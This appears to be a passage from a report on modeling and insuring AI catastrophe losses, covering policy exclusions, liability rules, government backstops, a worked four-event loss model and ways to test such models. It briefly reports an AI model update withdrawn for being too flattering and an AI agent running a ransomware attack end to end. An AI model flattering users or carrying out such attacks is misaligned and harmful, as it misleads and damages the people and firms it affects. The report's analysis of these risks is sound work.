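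If a wrong dose kills a patient, the family might sue both the hospital and the software vendor. A court might award $5 million and assign 40% to the hospital and 60% to the vendor, so the hospital's malpractice insurer would pay $2 million and the vendor's insurer $3 million. A model that charged the full award to both policies would count the loss twice. An insurer that covers both defendants would owe the full $5 million plus two sets of legal costs. It might not notice this exposure if separate departments sold the policies.

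### The new exclusions

Verisk writes standard policy wording for American insurers as well as building catastrophe models. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes when generative AI causes it |
|---|---|---|
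| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. An insurer that uses CG 40 48 would therefore still cover a burn caused by a chatbot's bad installation advice, but not a false accusation in a chatbot's answer. None of the three forms affects cyber or professional policies. The insurer Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability. It applies even when a policyholder fails to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

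Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The review counted exclusions that insurers may use, so it doesn't show how many policies contain one. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked permission to use, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

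RAND also studied insurance filings and sorted insurers' responses to AI into exclusions, endorsements, explicit cover and silence. According to Hinton's account of the study, most carriers are silent. RAND looked at the admitted market, where states license insurers and generally review their policy wording. Insurers outside that market take many of the largest and most unusual risks, usually without filing their wording, so the study could miss much of the specialist AI cover. A modeler working for one insurer should read that insurer's policies instead of relying on market-wide counts.

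The causal wording in an exclusion can change which events it removes from coverage. An exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output is broader than one of claims "for" AI output, and might apply to a truck crash on a route that an AI tool suggested. The definition of AI also affects what is excluded. Agents built on language models use generative AI, yet Verisk is considering further exclusions for agentic AI, so insurers may not be sure that the existing exclusions apply to everything an agent does.

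Even a clear exclusion may fail in practice. Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude losses from failures at foundation model providers, but they admit that such an exclusion is almost unenforceable without detailed logs. To show that the underlying model caused an error, a claims investigator might have to rerun the same prompts on that model without the customer's software, then check the customer's instructions and training data, and few claims would justify the expense. A modeler should therefore give c a value somewhat above zero for these losses and test how much this changes the total.

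Exclusions could also become less common if customers resist them. In October 2026, the broker Marsh told insurers that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Marsh has a financial interest in objecting because it makes money by arranging cover, but it is large enough to move a lot of business between insurers.

### The limits on offer

Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, and that liability cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he benefits from talk of a shortage, and Munich Re's policy may not be the kind of cover those companies want. Still, it would take 40 policies of $50 million each to provide $2 billion.

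According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. He is more worried about a mistake at an AI provider that produces claims from thousands of customers.

A buyer also needs to check what a policy with a high limit covers. Some AI policies cover only the model and use the customer has declared, according to Bloomberg Law, and others exclude systems whose output the customer can't explain. If a provider replaced its model halfway through the year, a customer could lose cover it had paid for.

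### When the payers run out

A court can order an AI developer to pay more than it owns. Anthropic has promised some customers indemnities with no upper limit, which move their losses onto Anthropic. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, also reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could pay many settlements the size of the copyright one, but a $100 billion judgment might leave it unable to meet its other commitments. Raising the money by selling shares would be hard, because investors would be wary of a company that had just caused a disaster.

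A developer's limited assets also weaken its reasons to be careful. Suppose a developer owns $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is $100 million. A safeguard that halves the chance would save society $500 million a year and the developer $50 million. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year, it benefits society overall but loses the developer money. Liability alone therefore won't persuade the developer to adopt it, though reputation, regulation or conscience may.

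Insurance can pay some of what a developer can't, as long as the insurers stay solvent. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners put the surplus of American property and casualty insurers (their assets minus their liabilities) at about $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024. Aon put reinsurers' capital worldwide at about $715 billion. The two figures can't be added together because some companies appear in both. In total, the industry has enough capital to pay for $100 billion of insured AI damage, but the same capital supports cover for hurricanes, car accidents and everything else. The losses would also fall unevenly, so one insurer could fail while its competitors had plenty of money and no duty to help.

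An AI disaster might also shrink insurers' capital just when they needed it. Much of that capital is in shares and bonds, and Trout and colleagues note that leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. If the disaster crashed the market, even an insurer with no AI claims would lose money on its investments, so insurers should simulate claims and investments in the same event, not claims alone. Anthropic's warning that the whole industry may lack capacity is therefore reasonable for the largest events, though no one has shown how large a loss would make the industry fail.

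A government can pay more than any insurer because it can tax and borrow. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in 2025. When a disaster destroys one region, taxes from the rest of the country can pay to rebuild it. But if an event costs every household $10,000, the government can repay them only by taking the same amount from them, now or later. It can still help those who suffered more than average, and borrowing can spread the cost over many years, but the population as a whole still bears the loss. The government also has little reason to compensate people in other countries, who may have suffered from the same AI model.

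After a disaster that kills everyone, no payment is possible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A larger insurance fund would do nothing about the existential ones. Payment can only partly make up for smaller disasters, because money can support the families of the dead but can't compensate the dead.

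### Sharing the loss among developers

In a mutual, the customers own the insurer and cover each other's losses. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for AI developers, modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear companies own. Members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to inspect each other and fund safety research together.

The mutual would need a model to set each member's contribution. If one developer's systems were twice as likely as the others' to cause a catastrophe, equal contributions would make the other members subsidize it. The model would also have to estimate how often a single cause, such as an attack that gets around every developer's safeguards, would hit several members at once. With perhaps five large members, the mutual could do little to average out its losses. A serious accident might also turn the public against AI and reduce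 every member's income just when the members had to pay for the losses. And a small group of competitors might agree on lax standards that suited all of them.

With catastrophe bonds, investors instead put money in a trust and receive high interest. If a defined event happens, they lose some or all of that money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. Because the cash is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to rely on the investors being able to pay later. Eling also thinks capital-market tools could become more important for AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire. But Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover for cyber risk, because the cover is expensive.

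A catastrophe bond needs a trigger that people can check and a model to estimate how often the event would occur. An outage of more than 72 hours at a named provider would work well as a trigger. "Loss of control" would be a poor one because investors and the insurer could argue for years about whether it had happened. Investors would also charge extra because they know far less about an AI system than its developer does.

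Bond prices might show how much risk of AI outages investors see, as some people hope, but they would not show how much risk of extinction investors see. Investors would lose everything in an extinction whether or not they held the bond, so they have no reason to ask for more interest because of that risk.

### Changing who owes the money

Under strict liability, a developer owes damages even if it took every reasonable precaution. Exclusive liability channels all claims to one party, so injured people can't sue the others. Some scholars want both for AI catastrophes, as with nuclear accidents. A modeler then wouldn't have to guess whether a court would find negligence or how it would divide the damages.

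Channeling claims to the developer also concentrates the loss on a company that may be unable to pay it, so the rule needs compulsory insurance or a requirement that other developers pay the rest. If patients could sue only the developer, a hospital could also have less reason to check doses. Letting the developer recover money from a careless hospital can reduce that problem, and Trout and colleagues say such regimes generally allow this. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing tougher liability in some areas with easier rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

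In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of that report, argues that courts should award punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a developer's conduct did limited harm but could have caused an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for the risk of losses beyond its means while it is still in business and has money.

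One way to set the amount is

damages per near miss = yearly catastrophe rate × unpaid loss ÷ yearly rate of near-miss awards

For the developer above, $900 billion of the $1 trillion loss would go unpaid. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected unpaid loss is $900 million a year. If near-miss awards happen once in 20 years, each should be $18 billion to match it.

The court would need a catastrophe model to get that number, which would be only as accurate as the catastrophe rate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 gives $1.8 billion, while 1 in 100 gives $180 billion, which the developer can't pay either. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, an $18 billion award would be 1,800 times as much, so the proposal would probably need new law.

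A large penalty also gives developers a reason to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues find signs in cyber insurance that firms already hide what investigators learn because they fear lawsuits. If near misses went unreported, modelers would lose some of their best evidence for the catastrophe rate. Weil's penalty might still work if companies faced heavy fines for concealment, but modelers would then have to estimate how many near misses stayed hidden. A developer could also reduce the damages awarded against it for near misses by fixing small, visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely.

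### The state as insurer of last resort

Cristian Trout made a separate case for government insurance in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would have to buy government cover for disasters too large for private insurers, at a price based on the risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk in surveys scored in a way designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help fund safety research.

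His strongest argument is that the government is already exposed to these losses, because it can't credibly promise to leave victims without help. Developers pay nothing for that protection. Charging them in advance would give them a reason to reduce the risk, and the government could demand security measures in return.

Trout and colleagues use the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as a precedent. Private insurers cover the first layer, about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes. Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion for this second layer, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum contribution in 2023 to about $158 million per reactor. Some 95 reactors would now provide roughly $15 billion, or nearly $16 billion with a surcharge for legal costs. Owners pay at most about $25 million per reactor each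 year, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect.

The third layer guarantees less than Trout and colleagues suggest when they say the government covers it. The act caps the industry's liability at the top of the second layer and commits Congress to consider what further help victims need, but it does not promise that the government will pay the rest.

Five AI developers could match the $15 billion by promising $3 billion each. Here is how losses of different sizes would fall if AI had the same layers and the government did pay the rest:

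| Loss | Private insurers | Developers together | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $84.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $500 million | $15 billion | $1.98 trillion |

To charge a fair fee for its layer, the government needs the exceedance curve. The expected yearly cost of a layer from a to b is

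∫ F(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

where F(x) is the yearly rate of losses above x. For a government layer from $15.5 billion to $1 trillion, the earlier extrapolation from ten AI losses a year above $10 million, with its three values of α, gives:

| α | Fair yearly fee for all developers |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | $420 million |
| 1.3 | $26 million |

The highest fee is nearly 300 times the lowest. The fee also depends on the top of the layer. With α at 0.7, raising the top to $10 trillion increases the fee to about $18 billion.

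The main objection to state cover is that the government would charge too little. Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The US flood insurance program has charged many homeowners too little for decades and owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. AI developers have more money for lobbying than homeowners do, and would point to the lowest estimate of the risk. If they won a low fee, government cover could encourage releases that no private insurer would support. Without state cover, though, developers would pay nothing and the government might still have to pay for the losses. A low fee could therefore be an improvement, provided the government doesn't give up safety rules in exchange for it.

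### When there is nothing to pay out

A model can help prevent a disaster even if nobody could pay for the losses. Suppose one safeguard would halve the rate of permanent loss of control and another, at the same cost, would cut it by a tenth. The first is better whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. An event tree can support this comparison without a reliable estimate of the total risk, but the comparison will be misleading if the tree omits the most likely route to disaster.

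A government could also charge developers in advance, because the fee acts as a tax on risky behavior and doesn't have to cover any future claim. Calculating the total fee requires the catastrophe rate, the weakest part of the model. The government could instead choose the total politically, for example to fund a certain amount of safety research, and use the model only to divide it among developers. A developer whose systems appear three times as risky as another's would pay three times as much.

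A model is less conclusive on whether to deploy a system at all. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster, and the model puts the added chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The developer must wait if it has to prove the release safe, but can go ahead if the regulator has to prove it dangerous. The law must assign the burden of proof, but the model can show which step in the event tree accounts for most of the range, so the developer knows what to test before asking again.

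## A small model worked through

A model with 1,000 firms and four events is small enough to check by hand, but it uses every part described so far. All its inputs are invented, and most are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Real models can start almost as small. In 2019, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube assigned frequencies and severities to 23 cyber scenarios and ran the model on a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019).

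### The firms and the events

Each firm has $2 million of daily revenue that depends on AI. Provider X supplies 500 of the firms, and half of those have a tested fallback. Every firm has the same policy, with a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit for each event. The policies exclude pandemics.

| Event | Annual rate | Firms hit | Loss at each firm | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day outage at X | 0.10 | 500 | 50% of exposed revenue without a fallback, 10% with one | none |
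| Flawed update at X | 0.03 | 500 | $8 million | none |
| AI-built worm | 0.02 | 400 | $20 million | none |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.001 | 1,000 | $100 million | 1 million |

Each firm's exposed revenue in the outage is $10 million, or five days at $2 million a day. The daily figure already excludes work that doesn't depend on AI, so the intensity is the full five days. The two percentages come from the earlier outage curve. Counting only lost revenue probably omits little, because lost business made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider in the 2019 study (Carrier Management, 2019).

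A compound Poisson process describes events that arrive at random, each bringing a loss of random size. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this kind of model to AI risk and notes that it works only if the modeler can specify the distribution of losses when an event happens. This example avoids the problem by giving each event a fixed loss.

### What each event costs

In the outage, the 250 firms without a fallback lose $5 million each and the 250 with one lose $1 million each:

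250 × $5 million + 250 × $1 million = $1.5 billion

After the deductible, the insurer pays $4 million to each firm in the first group, or $1 billion in all. It pays nothing to firms in the second group, because each firm's loss equals the deductible.

The flawed update costs 500 × $8 million = $4 billion. The insurer pays $7 million a firm, or $3.5 billion.

The worm costs 400 × $20 million = $8 billion. After the deductible, each firm's loss is $19 million, which is above the $10 million limit, so the insurer pays each firm $10 million, or $4 billion in total.

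The pandemic costs 1,000 × $100 million = $100 billion, and the insurer pays nothing.

These payments are correct only if all of a firm's losses from one event count as a single claim. If each firm could split its worm loss into two claims of $10 million, each with its own deductible and limit, the insurer would owe each firm $18 million, or $7.2 billion in total.

### The average year

Multiplying each event's loss by its annual rate gives its contribution to the average annual loss. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) does the same calculation with tables from RMS's software, which list a rate and an average loss for every event.

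| Event | Annual rate | Ground-up loss | Insured loss | Ground-up, per year | Insured, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 0.10 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $150 million | $100 million |
| Flawed update | 0.03 | $4 billion | $3.5 billion | $120 million | $105 million |
| Worm | 0.02 | $8 billion | $4 billion | $160 million | $80 million |
| Pandemic | 0.001 | $100 billion | nothing | $100 million | nothing |
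| All events | 0.151 | | | $530 million | $285 million |

The insured average works out to $285,000 a firm, but charging every firm that amount would be a mistake. If the worm is equally likely to hit any firm, expected claims per firm are:

| Kind of firm | Outage | Update | Worm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X, no fallback | $400,000 | $210,000 | $80,000 | $690,000 |
| Uses X, tested fallback | nothing | $210,000 | $80,000 | $290,000 |
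| Doesn't use X | nothing | nothing | $80,000 | $80,000 |

At a flat price of $285,000, firms that don't use X would tend to leave, and the insurer would lose $405,000 a year on each unprotected customer of X that stayed. To avoid this, the insurer needs to know only which provider each firm uses and whether the firm has tested a fallback.

The average of $285,000 is 2.85% of the limit, whereas cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. These invented inputs therefore imply much more risk than current cyber prices do.

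### Two exceedance curves

To build the exceedance curve for ground-up losses, the modeler sorts the events by size and adds up the rates from the largest down.

| Ground-up loss of at least | Combined rate | Chance in a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 0.151 | 14.0% | 7 years |
| $4 billion | 0.051 | 5.0% | 20 years |
| $8 billion | 0.021 | 2.1% | 48 years |
| $100 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

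The insured curve has only three steps.

| Insured loss of at least | Combined rate | Chance in a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.15 | 13.9% | 7 years |
| $3.5 billion | 0.05 | 4.9% | 20 years |
| $4 billion | 0.02 | 2.0% | 50 years |

The chance in a year is 1 − exp(−rate), and the last column is 1 divided by the rate. Some modelers divide 1 by the chance instead, which gives 50.5 years instead of 50 for the $4 billion loss and 7.2 years instead of 6.7 for the $1 billion loss. *Catastrophe Modeling*, a guide to the aggregate software, explains that the two definitions nearly agree for rare events and differ more for common ones.

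*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) builds a similar table for five categories of hurricane, but gives each a yearly probability and multiplies the chances that each doesn't happen. For insured losses of at least $3.5 billion, that method gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.94%, against 4.88% here. The choice between "at least" and "more than" matters more in such a small model, because no single event costs the insurer more than $4 billion.

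Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year losses. In this model, both are $4 billion for the insurer and $8 billion ground-up. Removing the pandemic wouldn't change these figures, because it is rarer than 1 in 250 years. So even a government that looked at ground-up losses would miss the worst event if it checked only those two return periods.

Two events can also happen in the same year. An outage and a flawed update together cost the insurer $4.5 billion, and a worm and an outage cost $5 billion. The chance that the year's total reaches $4 billion is therefore 2.3%, compared with 2.0% that a single event does. The 1-in-250-year total is $4.5 billion.

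Average annual losses from separate perils can be added, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* notes, but 1-in-100-year losses can't. Taken alone, the outage, the update and the worm have 1-in-100-year insured losses of $1 billion, $3.5 billion and $4 billion. These add up to $8.5 billion, more than twice the true 1-in-100-year loss for the largest event.

### Where the pandemic goes

The pandemic contributes nothing to the average insured loss, about a fifth of the average ground-up loss and all of the deaths. Expected deaths are 0.001 × 1 million = 1,000 a year, but nearly every modelled year has none and about one in a thousand has a million.

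The pandemic also accounts for 83% of the variance in yearly ground-up losses and raises their standard deviation from $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion. With fixed losses, the variance of the yearly total is the sum of each event's rate times the square of its loss. Valuing each death at $10 million would add $10 billion a year to the average loss, about 19 times the ground-up average.

The insurer's results correctly leave all of this out, because its policies exclude pandemics. But it would be wrong to treat $285 million a year as the cost of AI catastrophes.

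The absence of deaths in the other three events is also an assumption. If the flawed update killed 40 hospital patients, as in the earlier example, it would add 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 expected deaths a year. This would hardly change the total, but an event the insurer covers would then account for some of the deaths.

Simulation makes the pandemic's contribution to the average annual loss harder to estimate. Homer and Li describe a method that draws the number of events in a year and then picks each event in proportion to its rate. With these inputs, 10,000 simulated years would contain about 1,000 outages and ten pandemics. A run with five or fifteen pandemics wouldn't be unusual, and the estimated contribution would be $50 million with five and $150 million with fifteen. A modeler can reduce this noise by simulating many more years or, in a model this small, avoid it by calculating the average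 directly.

### Changing one input at a time

If the worm's rate rises fivefold, to 0.10 a year, the average annual insured loss more than doubles, to $605 million. The worm's $4 billion insured loss then occurs about once every 10 years instead of once every 50. But the 1-in-100-year loss from a single event stays at $4 billion, so an insurer that tracked only that figure would miss the increase in risk.

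If the pandemic's rate rises tenfold, to 0.01 a year, the average annual ground-up loss rises from $530 million to $1.43 billion and expected deaths rise to 10,000 a year. The average annual insured loss stays at $285 million. A $100 billion loss now happens once every 100 years on average, but the chance of one in any given year is 0.995%, just under 1%. The 1-in-100-year ground-up loss is therefore $100 billion if defined by average frequency, but still $8 billion if defined by a 1% yearly chance.

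This table changes one input at a time. The ranges are also invented, and they are wider where there is less evidence.

| Input | Range | Insured average, $ million | Ground-up average, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's customers with a fallback | 100% to 0% | 185 to 385 | 430 to 630 |
| Firms that use X | 300 to 700 | 203 to 367 | 422 to 638 |
| Outage rate | 0.05 to 0.20 | 235 to 385 | 455 to 680 |
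| Update rate | 0.006 to 0.15 | 201 to 705 | 434 to 1,010 |
| Worm rate | 0.004 to 0.10 | 221 to 605 | 402 to 1,170 |
| Pandemic rate | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 285 throughout | 440 to 1,430 |

Uncertainty about the rates of flawed updates and worms has the largest effect on the insured result. For the ground-up result, uncertainty about the pandemic rate has the largest effect, followed by the worm rate. This is mainly because the ranges for these rates are so wide. If every rate were uncertain by the same factor, no event would stand out, since each contributes between $100 million and $160 million to the ground-up average.

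The size of the worm's losses affects the economy far more than the insurer. If each firm lost $80 million instead of $20 million, the ground-up average would rise to $1.01 billion, but the insured average wouldn't change because every affected firm has already reached its policy limit. Raising the limit to $50 million, as on Munich Re's AI policy, would increase the insured average to $357 million.

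The spread of losses matters for limits as well as deductibles. Suppose the flawed update costs half of X's customers $2 million each and the other half $14 million each. The average is still $8 million, but the insurer now pays $1 million to each firm in the first half and $10 million to each in the second. Its total payout falls from $3.5 billion to $2.75 billion.

### Which inputs anyone could measure

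Revenue, deductibles and limits are in accounts and contracts. The number of firms that depend on X is harder to find, but X and its vendors could work it out between them.

Firms can test their fallbacks, although a test may not predict what happens in a real outage. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on September 3, 2026, and their providers have identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported trouble with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft 365, as described in Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update*. Anthropic blamed a failure at Microsoft. A firm that switched from one AI provider to the other could still have been unable to reach its email.

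If fallbacks worked at only 60% of the firms that had tested them, the insured average would rise from $285 million to $325 million. According to Artemis, CyberCube thinks the ability to recover may come to matter more than preventive controls for the size of interruption losses. The model is consistent with this, since giving all of X's customers a working fallback would save the insurer as much as preventing every outage. The savings are equal because of the $1 million deductible, and the fallbacks would remove only two-thirds of the ground-up outage loss.

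Short outages are easy to count, but the model needs the rate of five-day outages. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that Claude had two outages on November 13, 2026, one lasting two hours and the other about two and a half. A five-day outage is almost 50 times as long as the second. Suppose X has 50 outages a year of at least two hours, and the number lasting at least h hours is proportional to h^(−α). The yearly rate of five-day outages is then 0.83 if α is 1, 0.11 if α is 1.5 and 0.014 if α is 2. The range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the table may therefore be too narrow.

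Records from ordinary cloud services are of limited help. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that the time engineers took to contain them differed significantly between language model services and other cloud services.

Providers could count the flawed updates they withdraw and record how many customers each one reached. Trout and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed after a week in 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. From many such cases, providers could estimate the rate of bad updates, but they would learn much less about updates that cost 500 firms $8 million each. Gomes considers faulty model rollouts, cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents the only available substitutes for a history of AI catastrophes.

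There is even less evidence for the worm rate. Laux and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a July 2026 attack, as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent broke in, stole credentials and encrypted a company's database. This shows that one part of the worm scenario is possible, but the attack involved only one database, and the model needs the rate of attacks that spread to 400 firms.

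Nobody can measure the rate of engineered pandemics by waiting for them.

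## Testing the model and deciding what it may be used for

A modeler can learn something about the finished model sooner by testing its parts and its predictions of smaller events than by waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. A record with no catastrophes would have to run for about 330 years before it was 20 times as likely under the first model as under the second.

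### One part at a time

The exposure database is the easiest part to test. The modeler picks 50 firms at random, examines their contracts and system logs, and compares these with the database. If the database has the wrong AI provider for eight of them, the error rate is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. This test is also informative about rare events, because a provider's failure reaches the same customers whether it happens every month or once a century.

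Claims lawyers can test how the model applies policy terms by deciding a set of invented claims without seeing the model's answers. The modeler should also rerun the model with each important exclusion switched off. When British insurers had to estimate what they would owe if key cyber exclusions failed, their ability varied widely, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A modeler can test the damage function against insurance claims from real outages, but only at the intensities those outages reached. Event rates are harder to test, and the modeler has to start with frequent events.

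### Predicting small events

Before each quarter, the modeler can write down a probability for every possible number of outages at a provider, then score the forecast when the quarter ends. A common score is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual number, and higher scores are better. A model that gave it 30% scores −1.2, and one that gave it 10% scores −2.3. Forecasters can't expect to improve this score by stating probabilities they don't believe.

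A model's good scores on short outages are weaker evidence that it predicts long ones well. In the earlier example, a provider has 50 outages a year of at least two hours, and the number lasting at least h hours is proportional to h^(−α). If one year's outages give an estimate of 1.5 for α, the standard error is about 1.5 ÷ √50 = 0.21. The 95% range for α then implies between 0.02 and 0.6 outages a year of at least five days. Ten years of similar records would narrow that range to between 0.06 and 0.18.

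Even the narrower range is based on the assumption that long outages have the same causes as short ones, though a five-day outage might require a fire or a government order.

### Forecasting an incident held back from the model

After Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025, Moody's chose similar events from its cyber catalog, weighted them and sent the list to its clients, who could run those events against their own policies. *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST*, by Lister, Lawrence and Ali, describes this as a service for clients, but a modeler could turn the same steps into a test. The modeler would freeze the model as it stood before an incident, forecast the loss using only the facts known on the first day, and compare the forecast with paid claims a year later. Moody's reports no such comparison. The test would also need an incident that was not used to set the model's damage function.

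Failing a test on a past incident can reveal that the catalog contains nothing like the incident or that the model picks the wrong firms. Passing a single test is much less informative. A model whose 90% ranges contain the true loss only 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing a test on one incident and an 8% chance of passing five out of five. However many of these tests the team runs, they can't check the event's rate, because the team already knows that the event happened.

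### Comparing teams

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, has twice compared how insurers estimate cyber losses. In 2022 it gave general insurers and Lloyd's syndicates the same three events: a cloud outage, a theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the PRA's finding of "a large variation" in how likely participants thought these events were, with the most agreement on ransomware. In 2026 the PRA tested 25 insurers on a ransomware attack that disrupts manufacturing. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the insurers' methods varied considerably and relied heavily on professional judgment.

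When estimates for the same event differ widely, some of them must be badly wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because many insurers license the same software. *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026) reports that Moody's sent its clients modeling guidance for each scenario during the 2026 test. Two insurers who followed that guidance would count as one team. After the 2022 test, the PRA urged insurers to develop greater consensus. That would make their capital easier to compare, but if they reached consensus by copying each other, the PRA would lose its clearest sign that the estimates are unreliable.

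A shared model that anyone can alter is more useful, because teams can swap one assumption at a time until they find the one that causes their disagreement. The insurer Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re have built such a model for malware. They offer the results to the industry for free and let users enter their own assumptions, according to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken*.

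The PRA also looked at how insurers checked their own work in 2022. Gerken (2023), in *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback*, praises firms that tried a second method of calculation, compared their results with independent historical figures, and identified specific changes they had made in response to challenge. Whether the model changed is a good test of any review, because reviewers who spend a month on a model without changing anything probably had too little time or too little power.

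### Trying to break the event list

Outside reviewers should write their own lists of events before they see the catalog, or they will tend to think of variations on what is already there. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many events they all missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

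total events ≈ (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both

If one reviewer lists 40 events, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they found 50, so about ten are missing. The formula assumes that the reviewers think independently. Two cyber specialists will probably share blind spots, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A hospital pharmacist and a power grid engineer would be a better pair. The method can't show how likely or how large the missing events are.

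A language model could add thousands of candidate events with little effort, and weather modelers have begun to use generative AI in a similar way. Fathom, a company owned by Swiss Re, trained a system on about 1,000 years of simulated climate and used it to produce tens of thousands of years of weather. Fathom's scientific director warns in The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* that such systems can produce nonsense, including storms that look plausible but break the laws of physics. Weather modelers can check a storm against those laws, but someone who knows the systems involved has to judge whether an invented AI event could happen.

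### Three ways to be misled

Simulating more years reduces only the random error in the simulation, so a poor estimate can look exact. In the four-event model, a million simulated years would give an average annual insured loss of $285 million, plus or minus about $2 million. But varying the rate of flawed updates within its invented range gave averages from $201 million to $705 million. The modeler should report this wider range and round the figures.

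Inputs may also describe systems that customers no longer use. Giving rates an expiry date helps, provided it is counted from the date of the evidence rather than the date of entry. Large exercises also go out of date. The PRA finished designing its 2022 scenarios in March of that year and reported the results in January 2023, and ChatGPT was released between those dates.

Commercial pressure is harder to detect. According to The Decoder, an unnamed modeler told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is one person's opinion, from an article about models of natural disasters. An insurer who always buys the lowest estimate will hold too little capital even if every modeler is honest. Suppose five firms build models, and about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor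 of two of the true loss. The lowest of the five will typically be about 45% of the true loss. With AI, the mistake could last for years because there are few claims to check the estimates against.

The sales incentives described earlier push loss estimates up instead. An insurer can protect itself by choosing among models based on their test results before running any of them on its own policies. A regulator could also ask for the loss estimates from the models the insurer rejected.

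### Which uses the evidence can support

| Use | Is a scenario without a probability enough? | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking scenarios by size | Yes | Damage estimates good enough to put them in order |
| Limiting accumulation | Yes | A record of who depends on each supplier |
| Stress tests | Yes | Reinsurance terms and market conditions |
| Pricing | No | An annual rate |
| Setting capital | Only for a minimum | The exceedance curve at the required level |
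| Releasing an AI model | Enough to delay, not to approve | The change in risk that the release would cause |

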